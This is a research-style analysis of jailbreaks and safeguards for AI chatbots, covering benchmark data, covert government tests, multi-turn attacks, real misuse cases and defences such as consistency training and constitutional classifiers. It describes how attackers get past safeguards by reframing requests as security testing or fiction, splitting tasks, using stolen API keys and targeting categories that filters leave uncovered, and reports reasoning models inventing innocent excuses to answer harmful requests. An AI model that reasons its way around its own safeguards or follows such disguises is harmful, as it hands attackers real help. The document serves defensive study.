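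The comparison between small and large models is also somewhat unfair. Maple and colleagues meant to tune their attacks before the test on three models outside the benchmark, but one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the benchmark's small models. They acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The plain rates don't estimate how often models fail on a category in general, because the 24 requests in each category are not a random sample. The team ran about 12,000 requests on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers then picked 24 from each that were short, direct and easy to rewrite. This selection makes sense for testing jailbreaks, since a jailbreak can add little to a request that most models already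 answer.

The plain rates also come from few answers. Eight models each answered 24 requests per category, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. Two more would have raised it to 2.6%.

The results don't cover the type of attack closest to reframing. The team built a twelfth attack, in a class called "content framing and deception", but left it out because of a problem with the judge. MLCommons keeps the details of the other eleven secret and reports them only by how they work, not by whether they made a request from one harm category look like one from another. Disguises clearly matter in general, but the published results can't show whether it helps to make a request look like it belongs to a less guarded category.

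MLCommons also publishes only separate totals for each category, attack type and model, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't check whether role-play works better for violent crimes than for fraud, or whether one model's safeguards are much more uneven than average.

The scoring rules also differ between categories. In nine of the eleven, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. An answer that condones a crime but contains no useful instructions is therefore scored as unsafe, although it is of little use to an attacker. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, an answer counts as unsafe only if it gives practical help. These two categories had some of the smallest gaps, and the narrower rule may be part of the reason.

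### An impossible error rate

To check the judge, Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels on 859 answers. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The effect of such errors is easy to calculate with a formula from *Noisy but Valid* (2026):

flagged rate = F + (T − F) × true unsafe rate

Here T is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, 83.6%, and F is the share of safe answers that it flags. If F were 37.9%, the judge would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. In the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of the attacked answers. Solving the formula with the calibration figures gives a true unsafe rate of −42%, which is impossible.

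The judge must therefore have made far fewer false flags in the benchmark than in the calibration, plausibly because the calibration answers were harder to judge. They came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, whereas the benchmark probably contains many clear refusals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting raw scores for the judge's errors, but the correction only works with error rates that apply to the answers being scored, and nobody has published those for this benchmark.

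The next table therefore uses assumed values of F, with T kept at 83.6%.

| False flags, plain | False flags, attacked | True unsafe rate, plain | True unsafe rate, attacked | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 |
| 5% | 12% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 |

If the judge was equally unreliable in both rounds, the true gap is somewhat larger than reported. If it wrongly flagged attacked answers more often, most of the gap could disappear. The last row is plausible because Maple and colleagues found that answers to jailbreaks are harder for both people and AI judges to assess.

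Small differences between categories are even less certain. Suppose two categories both have a true attacked rate of 12%, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of safe answers in one and 14% in the other. The measured rates would be 17.1% and 22.4%. Attacked rates across the benchmark span less than eight points, so ranking the categories by them would be a mistake.

The evidence that disguises can work at all is much stronger. The judge in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes, because an answer had to pass three separate checks. Errors that rare can't explain the hundreds of jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found to work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Many of those jailbreaks used role-play or presented the request as a document to complete.

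### Harmful content and alarming words

Surface changes may achieve so little partly because models respond mainly to what a request asks for. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, using four groups of 120 requests. The groups covered harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words such as violent terms. Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at any results.

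| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% |

Kwon then used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature raises the log-odds of a refusal. The coefficient was 5.12 for harmful content and 2.20 for alarming words. The exact size of the first coefficient means little because the model refused every harmful request, so the data put no upper limit on it. The second is probably too high because the two harmless groups came from different collections, and some of the difference between them may be due to style or subject rather than the alarming words.

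The first problem doesn't arise with a second small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which didn't refuse everything. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. The coefficients were 2.83 for harmful content and 0.55 for alarming words, so harmful content multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 17 and alarming words by less than 2.

Presentation therefore matters, but vocabulary is a minor part of it. Removing the alarming words from a harmful request gained an attacker 7 percentage points on one model and nothing on the other. Such words affected harmless users far more, since Qwen refused more than half of the innocent requests that merely sounded bad. Kwon's comparison makes it less surprising that cosmetic changes mostly fail. It can't explain why role-play works, because he didn't vary the apparent purpose or setting of a request, which role-play changes.

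### When the model invents the innocent explanation

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and there they sometimes invent an innocent purpose for the request, so an attacker doesn't always have to supply one.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied this by giving open models 2,000 harmful requests. They split each chain of thought into three stages: identifying the risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model's reasoning identified the harm and then overrode that judgement. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

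Depending on the model, 37–41% of these reversals involved reinterpreting the request as benign, for example as educational. Most of the others involved reasoning that an answer was acceptable if it included a warning. Benign reinterpretation therefore contributed to about 38% of all unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1.

The reasoning does not seem to have caused most of these failures. When Mao and colleagues turned reasoning off in Qwen3-32B, the share of harmful answers fell from 41.5% to 30.9%. That is still about three quarters of the original rate, so the model often seems to have produced an excuse for an answer it would have given anyway. The requests also came from a collection of jailbreaks, so users may have supplied some of the innocent explanations themselves.

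Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, avoided that second difficulty by using plainly harmful requests. The open models they studied gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before extra training in mathematics or coding, and 60–95% of the time afterwards. In 20–60% of those later unsafe answers, the model first reasoned its way out of refusing in its chain of thought. This happened across the harm categories in the test. A mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail counted as unsafe, but this low bar alone can't explain such a large increase.

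Yong and Bach also have some evidence that the excuses contribute to the model's compliance. In 102 cases from one 7-billion-parameter model, they stopped the reasoning at the sentence containing the excuse and had the model rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse. The original sentences weakened the model's internal signal of harm and strengthened its tendency to comply, while the replacements had almost no effect on either. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

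Both teams found that fairly simple training helps a lot. Mao and colleagues identified the step where the model's reasoning went wrong, either rewrote it or added a self-check after it, and trained the model on the corrected version. On Qwen3-32B, the average unsafe rate over five tests fell from 39.81% to 6.13% with rewriting and to 9.88% with the self-check. The model's average score on mathematics, science and coding fell only slightly, from 85.77% to 84.91% with rewriting and 83.57% with the self-check. But on the hardest of the five tests, an automated jailbreak still succeeded 17% of the time after rewriting, down from 80%.

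Yong and Bach mixed 50 safety examples into about 1,000 reasoning examples. The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, but jailbreaks still worked 14–20% of the time. The reasoning behind about 37% of the model's safe answers still contained an excuse for complying, so the training had mostly taught the model to refuse despite such excuses.

These results probably overstate the problem for today's leading commercial models. Timm and colleagues report that more reasoning generally makes such models harder to jailbreak, because they have more opportunity to detect a disguised request. Training may well explain the difference. The models that Yong and Bach studied had been trained to reason about mathematics and code but not about safety, and a developer that omits training in safety reasoning can lose protection in every harm category at once.

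### Do general jailbreaks make category gaps unimportant?

If one jailbreak worked equally well for every harm, an attacker would have no reason to look for a weak category, and some evidence suggests that this is the case. In the MLCommons benchmark, disguising requests shrank the ratio between the weakest and strongest categories from 13 to 1.5. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In FAR.AI's tests, jailbreaks put together by an expert were more likely than random ones to work in three or more of the five domains, even though the expert hadn't designed them for any particular domain. A few individual techniques raised the success rate in every domain on both vulnerable models.

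The opposing evidence is stronger for models whose developers have put special effort into protecting one category. Most of FAR.AI's random jailbreaks worked in only one domain, and none of the expert's more general ones worked reliably in biology on Grok 4.5. The judge's errors in biology can hardly explain why none did. Evidently, even a fairly general jailbreak can fail where the developer has added extra safeguards.

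Other work also finds that differences between categories persist under attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested jailbreaks on models in their ordinary state and under altered conditions. Under the altered conditions, jailbreaks succeeded in a wide range of harm categories but at very different rates, and they succeeded less often in categories involving direct threats to human life. This is compatible with the MLCommons results, where violent crimes had the largest gap but a below-average unsafe rate even under attack.

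False flags may also explain part of the narrowing in the MLCommons results, because they make categories look more alike. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of safe answers in every category, the lowest and highest attacked rates, 14.78% and 22.66%, would correspond to true rates of 3.9% and 14.9%. The true rate in the weakest category would then be almost four times that in the strongest, rather than one and a half times. Averaging over eight models hides further differences, since each model can be weakest in a different category.

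General jailbreaks therefore probably reduce the differences in protection between categories without eliminating them. The choice of category hardly matters to an attacker with a working jailbreak if the model protects every category equally poorly. But if the developer has added extra defences around biology, the same jailbreak may work for fraud, hacking and explosives and still fail for biology, so the attacker has a reason to prefer the categories protected only by refusal training.

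## Do people do this to deployed products?

People get harmful help from public chatbots by disguising their requests, splitting them into pieces or going to another model. Nobody knows how many of these people look for the harm category with the weakest protection, because the available evidence comes from tests and cases of real misuse, and neither can show how many do.

Testers who pose as attackers know how often they tried and how often they succeeded, so they can show that a product's safeguards fail and sometimes how often. But they choose the harms in advance, so their results don't show which harms a real attacker would choose. Cases of real misuse show what attackers wanted, but only for attackers who were caught.

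### A covert test by the US government

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested whether public chatbots would help plan an attack. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the design. GAO tested the four most used platforms as of that April. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

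GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that the platforms' safeguards reacted every time, with responses that included refusing, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

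None of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, a job GAO thinks would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Much of what the attacker gains is the saved work, so GAO's result is a good reply to people who defend a weak safeguard by saying the information is on the internet anyway.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they test their systems continually, have several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. The products have therefore changed since the test, but nobody has repeated it to see whether the changes were enough.

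GAO ran the test only once on each platform. If every test had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of four successes out of four would be

p⁴

If each test had a 47% chance of success, all of them would succeed about 5% of the time. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate much below half, at least for testers with GAO's skills and up to 12 hours to spend, but it is consistent with any higher rate. Because every test succeeded, the result can't be used to rank the platforms or the scenarios. GAO also withheld which platform produced which plan.

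Neither scenario involved biological weapons, which had the strongest protection in most tests of commercial models up to that summer. GAO may have picked harms that were easier than average to get help with, though it had no obvious reason to do so on purpose. It also kept its exact methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators disguised their requests as a different kind or used a jailbreak that would have worked on any request.

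The suspended accounts are more informative. Closing accounts was one way, in the earlier comparison of routes, to make repeated attempts impractical. Suspensions didn't stop GAO, and they probably won't stop anyone who can open a new account in a few minutes.

### Ordinary questions from people who hint at violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a very different test in March 2026. Their researchers posed as users who seemed interested in violence, and their prompts combined practical questions with hints such as racist or antisemitic ideas. They used no jailbreak. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

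CCDH tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios. About 75% of the 720 responses gave actionable help. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped.

These rates are far above the 1.56% that MLCommons found for plain requests about violent crimes. The models and scoring differed, but I suspect most of the gap comes from the questions.

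MLCommons' requests stated the harmful aim outright, but a question about a school's layout or which rifle to choose looks ordinary without the rest of the conversation.

Some of these questions probably escaped the violence category despite the hints around them, but not all did. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles, so it had apparently noticed the danger. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models, which often identified a risk and then answered anyway. The hints were also clear enough for a model to notice, since Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses.

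Asking the same questions without the hints could distinguish the two failures. A chatbot that refused just as rarely was ignoring the context, while one that refused less often was using the context but giving it too little weight.

The test provides little evidence about attackers who look for weak categories, because a careful attacker would leave out the hints. Without them, the question about the school could have come from a new parent. CCDH measured protection against people who reveal what they intend, which matters because such people exist. Before a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. OpenAI had banned the person who carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but she opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT.

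### Attackers who keep talking

Both GAO and a real attacker can respond to a refusal, which most benchmarks don't allow. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) measures how much this helps. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single messages each, then with a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on six of the models.

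| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages but failed more than twice as often in conversations. The three Amazon models, by contrast, did much better in conversations than on single messages. Conley and Chang don't establish why. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the change in a model's score reflects the choice of attacks as well as the extra turns.

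The choice of model affected success much more than the attacker's strategy did. Conley and Chang sorted the conversations into five broad strategies, whose average success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each strategy, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which an attacker usually gained more by changing models than by changing aims.

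Cisco's success rates by category, which range from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, are not a reliable guide for an attacker looking for the weakest defenses. The murder figure comes from 75 attacks, or five per model. Conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so each model's five may all come from one conversation about one request. Cisco also deliberately chose difficult prompts for some sensitive subjects, including violence. In the single-message tests, hate speech had the highest success rate of any content type, at 27.53%, whereas harassment was the best-protected category in the HarmBench comparisons. The choice of prompts could easily account for this reversal.

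A headline in The Next Web made the findings sound more specific than they were by putting the 88% figure next to a claim about bioweapon queries. That figure covers every kind of harm in the test and comes from one model with its reasoning switched off. The article also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the filters and instructions that a company may add, so the published rates aren't for deployed products. A finished product could do better, especially on biology, where developers rely heavily on separate classifiers.

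### False purposes in real cases

The best-known case of real misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Capitol Releases' *Senators Hassan, Ernst Sound Alarm on Chinese AI-Enabled Hackers*, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies in several countries. They presented the intrusions as legitimate security testing, and the model carried out most of the campaign with little human involvement.

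This is an almost pure case of reframing, and the attackers lost very little by it. A legitimate tester and a spy want the model to do many of the same things to a network, so an answer that suits the false purpose also suits the real one. In the terms used earlier, v stays close to 1. Cybersecurity is unusual in this respect. Someone who disguises a request for weapon instructions as a request for a short story may get a story without usable instructions.

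Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a less technical example. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to run a propaganda operation through a local radio station, including a system for scoring staff on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, intending to make them targets for the security forces. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Because the operator disguised these requests only after Claude objected, they are better evidence of a deliberate search for a workaround than a request that carried a false purpose from the start.

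Many attackers don't need to disguise their requests, because the part of the job they give the model is harmless in itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages. A filter that sees one such message has little evidence of fraud, and a strict filter would block many innocent people. In a few cases, members of another Cambodian network even told the model what they did for a living, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

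Others ask about the best-defended subjects. According to The Next Web, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI made the model more capable, and experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of these users may only have been curious, but they evidently didn't choose biology for its weak safeguards, since Claude's restrictions on the subject were strict enough to block disease researchers. ABC News mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with Claude's help, and weak safeguards on another subject, such as fraud, would have been no use to them.

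### Splitting the work

The operators in the espionage campaign also broke the intrusion into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. This can defeat a safeguard that judges each request separately, much as the translated scam messages do.

In Anthropic's more recent cyber cases, attackers often split up their work, but mostly for speed rather than to hide its purpose. One group of Chinese-speaking operators had a lead AI agent divide up its reconnaissance and send the pieces to many other agents working in parallel. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, who targeted political parties and media organisations, also managed a set of agents. Programmers with honest aims organise large jobs in the same way. Splitting a task is therefore poor evidence that an attacker meant to hide its purpose, although it may still have that effect.

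### Another model or somebody else's account

In one case in OpenAI's report, refusal doesn't seem to have prevented the harm. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers.

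The operators may have taken the refused request to a less guarded model, but the effort also had hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. The case does show how little a company normally learns after a refusal. OpenAI knew what happened next only because the user came back with documents about the effort.

Weak safeguards are only one possible reason to run a model on one's own computers. Doing so may also be cheaper, and no company can close the user's account.

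Other attackers use stolen access to commercial models. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which brokers sell this access to fraudulent resellers. The models still have their safeguards, so buyers probably want a lower price or an account in somebody else's name rather than weaker safeguards. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

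Criminals steal API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid model, from companies that have left them exposed. According to Anthropic's report, the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases, the keys' owners paid for the usage and the activity appeared under their names. This weakens account monitoring in every harm category, because a ban first affects the victim.

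Some attackers care more about how capable a model is than how weak its safeguards are. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all of them failed.

Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. The others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic partly credits the stronger cyber safeguards on its newer models. That is plausible, but attackers may also have had less time with those models or found the older ones good enough. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without knowing how many people used each model and for how long.

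### Why the cases can't be counted

In the cybercrime cases described here, attackers repeatedly use stolen access and split up their work, and a few of the most detailed accounts in this section show attackers giving false purposes. Some attackers also change models, but the reason is rarely clear. None of the cases clearly shows target substitution after a refusal. Turning these observations into percentages would be a mistake.

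Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says in its report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has found. This selection probably makes clever disguises look more common than they are, because plain requests, such as a scammer asking for a translation, are less interesting to read about.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, chosen because they had enough detail to classify, and recorded which steps of a cyberattack each user wanted help with. About 84% of the users sought help with "defense evasion", a standard term for hiding from a victim's security software, not for getting past Claude's safeguards. The analysis didn't classify how people framed their requests, and because every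 account was banned for cyber misuse, it can't show whether anyone had switched from another harm category.

Detection creates a bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as the company's ways of finding suspicious activity. An attacker who moves to a category that the tools cover poorly is less likely to appear in any report. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 attackers stay in a closely watched category, where the company catches 50%, and another 1,000 move to a neglected one, where it catches 5%. The company would find 500 who stayed and 50 who moved. Only 9% of its cases would involve switching, although half of the attackers had switched. A lack of published examples is therefore weak evidence that switching is rare.

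Even a complete record of harmful requests would leave the motive uncertain, because someone who asks for help with a scam may have wanted that all along or may have tried something else first. The order of a person's requests is more useful evidence. A developer could take a random sample of accounts that had a request refused, look at what those people asked for next, and compare them with similar accounts that got an answer. If refusals push people towards poorly guarded categories, the refused group should make more requests in those categories. The study would still miss anyone who opened a new account or went to another company, both of which are easy for an attacker to do.

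## Which defences close the gaps?

No single defence closes the gaps. Training a model to ignore disguises protects well against reframing, but it doesn't strengthen a poorly protected category. Filters for one subject, or the removal of dangerous training data about it, can make that subject much harder to misuse, but this gives attackers more reason to pick a different one. A developer has to find and strengthen the model's weakest categories to deal with target substitution, so testing matters as much as the safeguards.

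### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the same request stated plainly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests a new version of this method on three small open models.

The method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, never changes and reads the plain harmful request, which it refuses. The other copy, the student, reads the same request inside a role-play or an invented scenario and writes an answer. For every token in that answer, the training compares how likely each copy was to write it:

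d = log P(token | student, disguised request) − log P(token | teacher, plain request)

Suppose the student starts its answer with "Sure", and it assigned that word a probability of 0.8 while the teacher assigned it 0.001. Then d is about 6.7, and training makes the word less likely. If the student instead starts a refusal, with a probability of 0.1 from the student and 0.9 from the teacher, d is about −2.2, and training makes the refusal more likely. Over many answers, the student learns to respond as if the disguise weren't there.

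In older versions, the student copied refusals the teacher wrote in advance. In the new "on-policy" version, the student learns from its own current answers. Han and colleagues trained both versions on 100 requests from HarmBench and tested them on others. They also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 tries per request. The table shows how many of 83 new requests each attacker succeeded on.

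| Model | No consistency training | Copying fixed refusals | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results are strong, though 83 requests are too few to rule out a true rate of about 4%. Training all three models took only about 16 hours.

The loss of ability was larger than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on a graduate-level science test and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a mathematics test. The other two models kept most of their science and mathematics ability but became worse at following detailed instructions, where Qwen3-4B's score fell from 84.3% to 68.4%. Copying fixed refusals did far more damage to gpt-oss-20b, which scored 3.5% on the science test afterwards. Random guessing would score about 25% on that test, so the model's perfect record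 against the attacker may only mean that it had stopped giving useful answers to anything.

All the jailbreaks in training and testing used role-play or invented scenarios, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of disguising a request. The jailbreak tests also included no harmless role-play, so they don't measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests from novelists.

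Consistency training does not prevent target substitution, because the student can only learn refusals that the teacher already gives. If the training worked perfectly on the models in the MLCommons figures, disguised requests would get unsafe answers exactly as often as plain ones. The unsafe rate for violent crimes would fall from 16.67% to 1.56%, but the rate for privacy would fall only from 20.60% to 17.71%. The weakest category would then have 13 times the unsafe rate of the strongest, compared with about 1.5 times under attack today. Attackers set on one well-guarded harm would be worse off, but those who don't mind which harm they get help with would have a stronger reason to switch.

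### Safe-completion training

Refusal training makes a model decide whether a request is acceptable, so the wording can matter more than the information requested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

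Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. During training, one grader scores how well an answer complies with the safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

In an example with invented numbers, a fully detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. A flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, which also gives 0.10. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.60, so the model learns to write the overview. OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activities to match. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse any request that looked too much like one for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it must judge whether the answer would make a harmful act substantially easier, so it may describe car thieves' methods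 in broad terms but may not give instructions.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one of which was trained with safe-completion. They collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

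The paper sorts the requests into four categories: illegal activities (67%), hate (14%), sensitive information (10%) and erotic content (9%). In the controlled comparison, safety improved most for dual-use requests about illegal activities and malicious requests involving hate. It fell slightly for malicious requests about illegal activities, though the authors think the extra failures were mostly mild. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in all four categories, which is encouraging. But "illegal activities" covers everything from shoplifting to biological weapons, so a model could easily have a good average in that category and still handle some kinds of request badly.

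On 620 requests related to biological risks, safe-completion training made the controlled model more helpful but no safer. The stronger result on these requests was that failures were less severe, with graders rating 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5's training therefore tends to lower the value of an unsafe answer to an attacker as well as the chance of getting one.

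The automated helpfulness scores are a little too favourable because they include only answers that graders marked as safe. If o3 gave a fireworks technician a complete answer and the grader marked it unsafe, that answer was left out of o3's average. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activities, whether or not the answers were safe. They found the safe-completion version of the controlled model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They also rated slightly more of the safe-completion version's answers as safe (90% against 87%).

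Safe-completion training should help against reframing, because a false purpose doesn't change what the answer contains. The evidence for this is indirect, since the tests used ordinary ChatGPT requests rather than requests from attackers who adapt. The training can't help much when harmful and legitimate users need the same content. For example, the hackers who posed as security testers wanted the same content as real testers, and the text of a translated message from a fake law firm contains nothing dangerous.

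The method could reduce target substitution too, because one training process covers every category that has a written policy. OpenAI would still need to write a good policy for each harm and check that the grader applies it well. If no policy mentions a harm, the safety score does not train the model to hold back on it.

### Classifiers for one subject

Anthropic's best-known filters are its Constitutional Classifiers. Developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed, and use it to generate training examples. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A classifier trained on these examples checks requests and answers.

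Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version of its classifiers, which checked requests and answers separately. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Because the checks were separate, attackers could get past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless text or by having the model answer in coded terms. These attacks also made the model less capable. In tests of two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

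Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it, which makes coded answers easier to spot. To save money, a very cheap probe first checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

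final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to miss different attacks. The table compares four designs the team tested. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
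|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is beyond doubt. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final design at about 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row's rate comes from one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testing was thorough, though. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for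 the third design, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%, but the team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from something other than the new design, such as a different threshold. Still, protection against weapons of mass destruction is well worth one refusal in 2,000 requests.

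OpenAI also monitors biology in two stages, but its first stage filters by topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier passes only biological content to a second check that uses more compute. This is efficient, but an attacker who makes a biological request look like something else could avoid the second check. Anthropic trained its first stage to detect jailbreak attempts directly, which should make this less of a problem. Cunningham and colleagues give no block rates for OpenAI's system, so we can't tell from their paper which approach works better.

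#### What the filters leave out

The rules behind these Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the classifiers aren't designed to stop scams. Claude Fable 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers, which, according to Anthropic, should block ransomware and phishing that delivers malware. They don't cover fraud without malware, general financial crime or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers block some of these. In a simple case of target substitution, someone who wants money and can't get help with ransomware could therefore try one of these other crimes instead.

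Filters can stop more reframed requests if they also block the legitimate activity that attackers would pretend to be doing. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The hackers in the espionage campaign falsely claimed to be doing this, and that claim should no longer help them on Fable 5. The classifiers also block real testers, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking them until it has a better way to give access to people it trusts.

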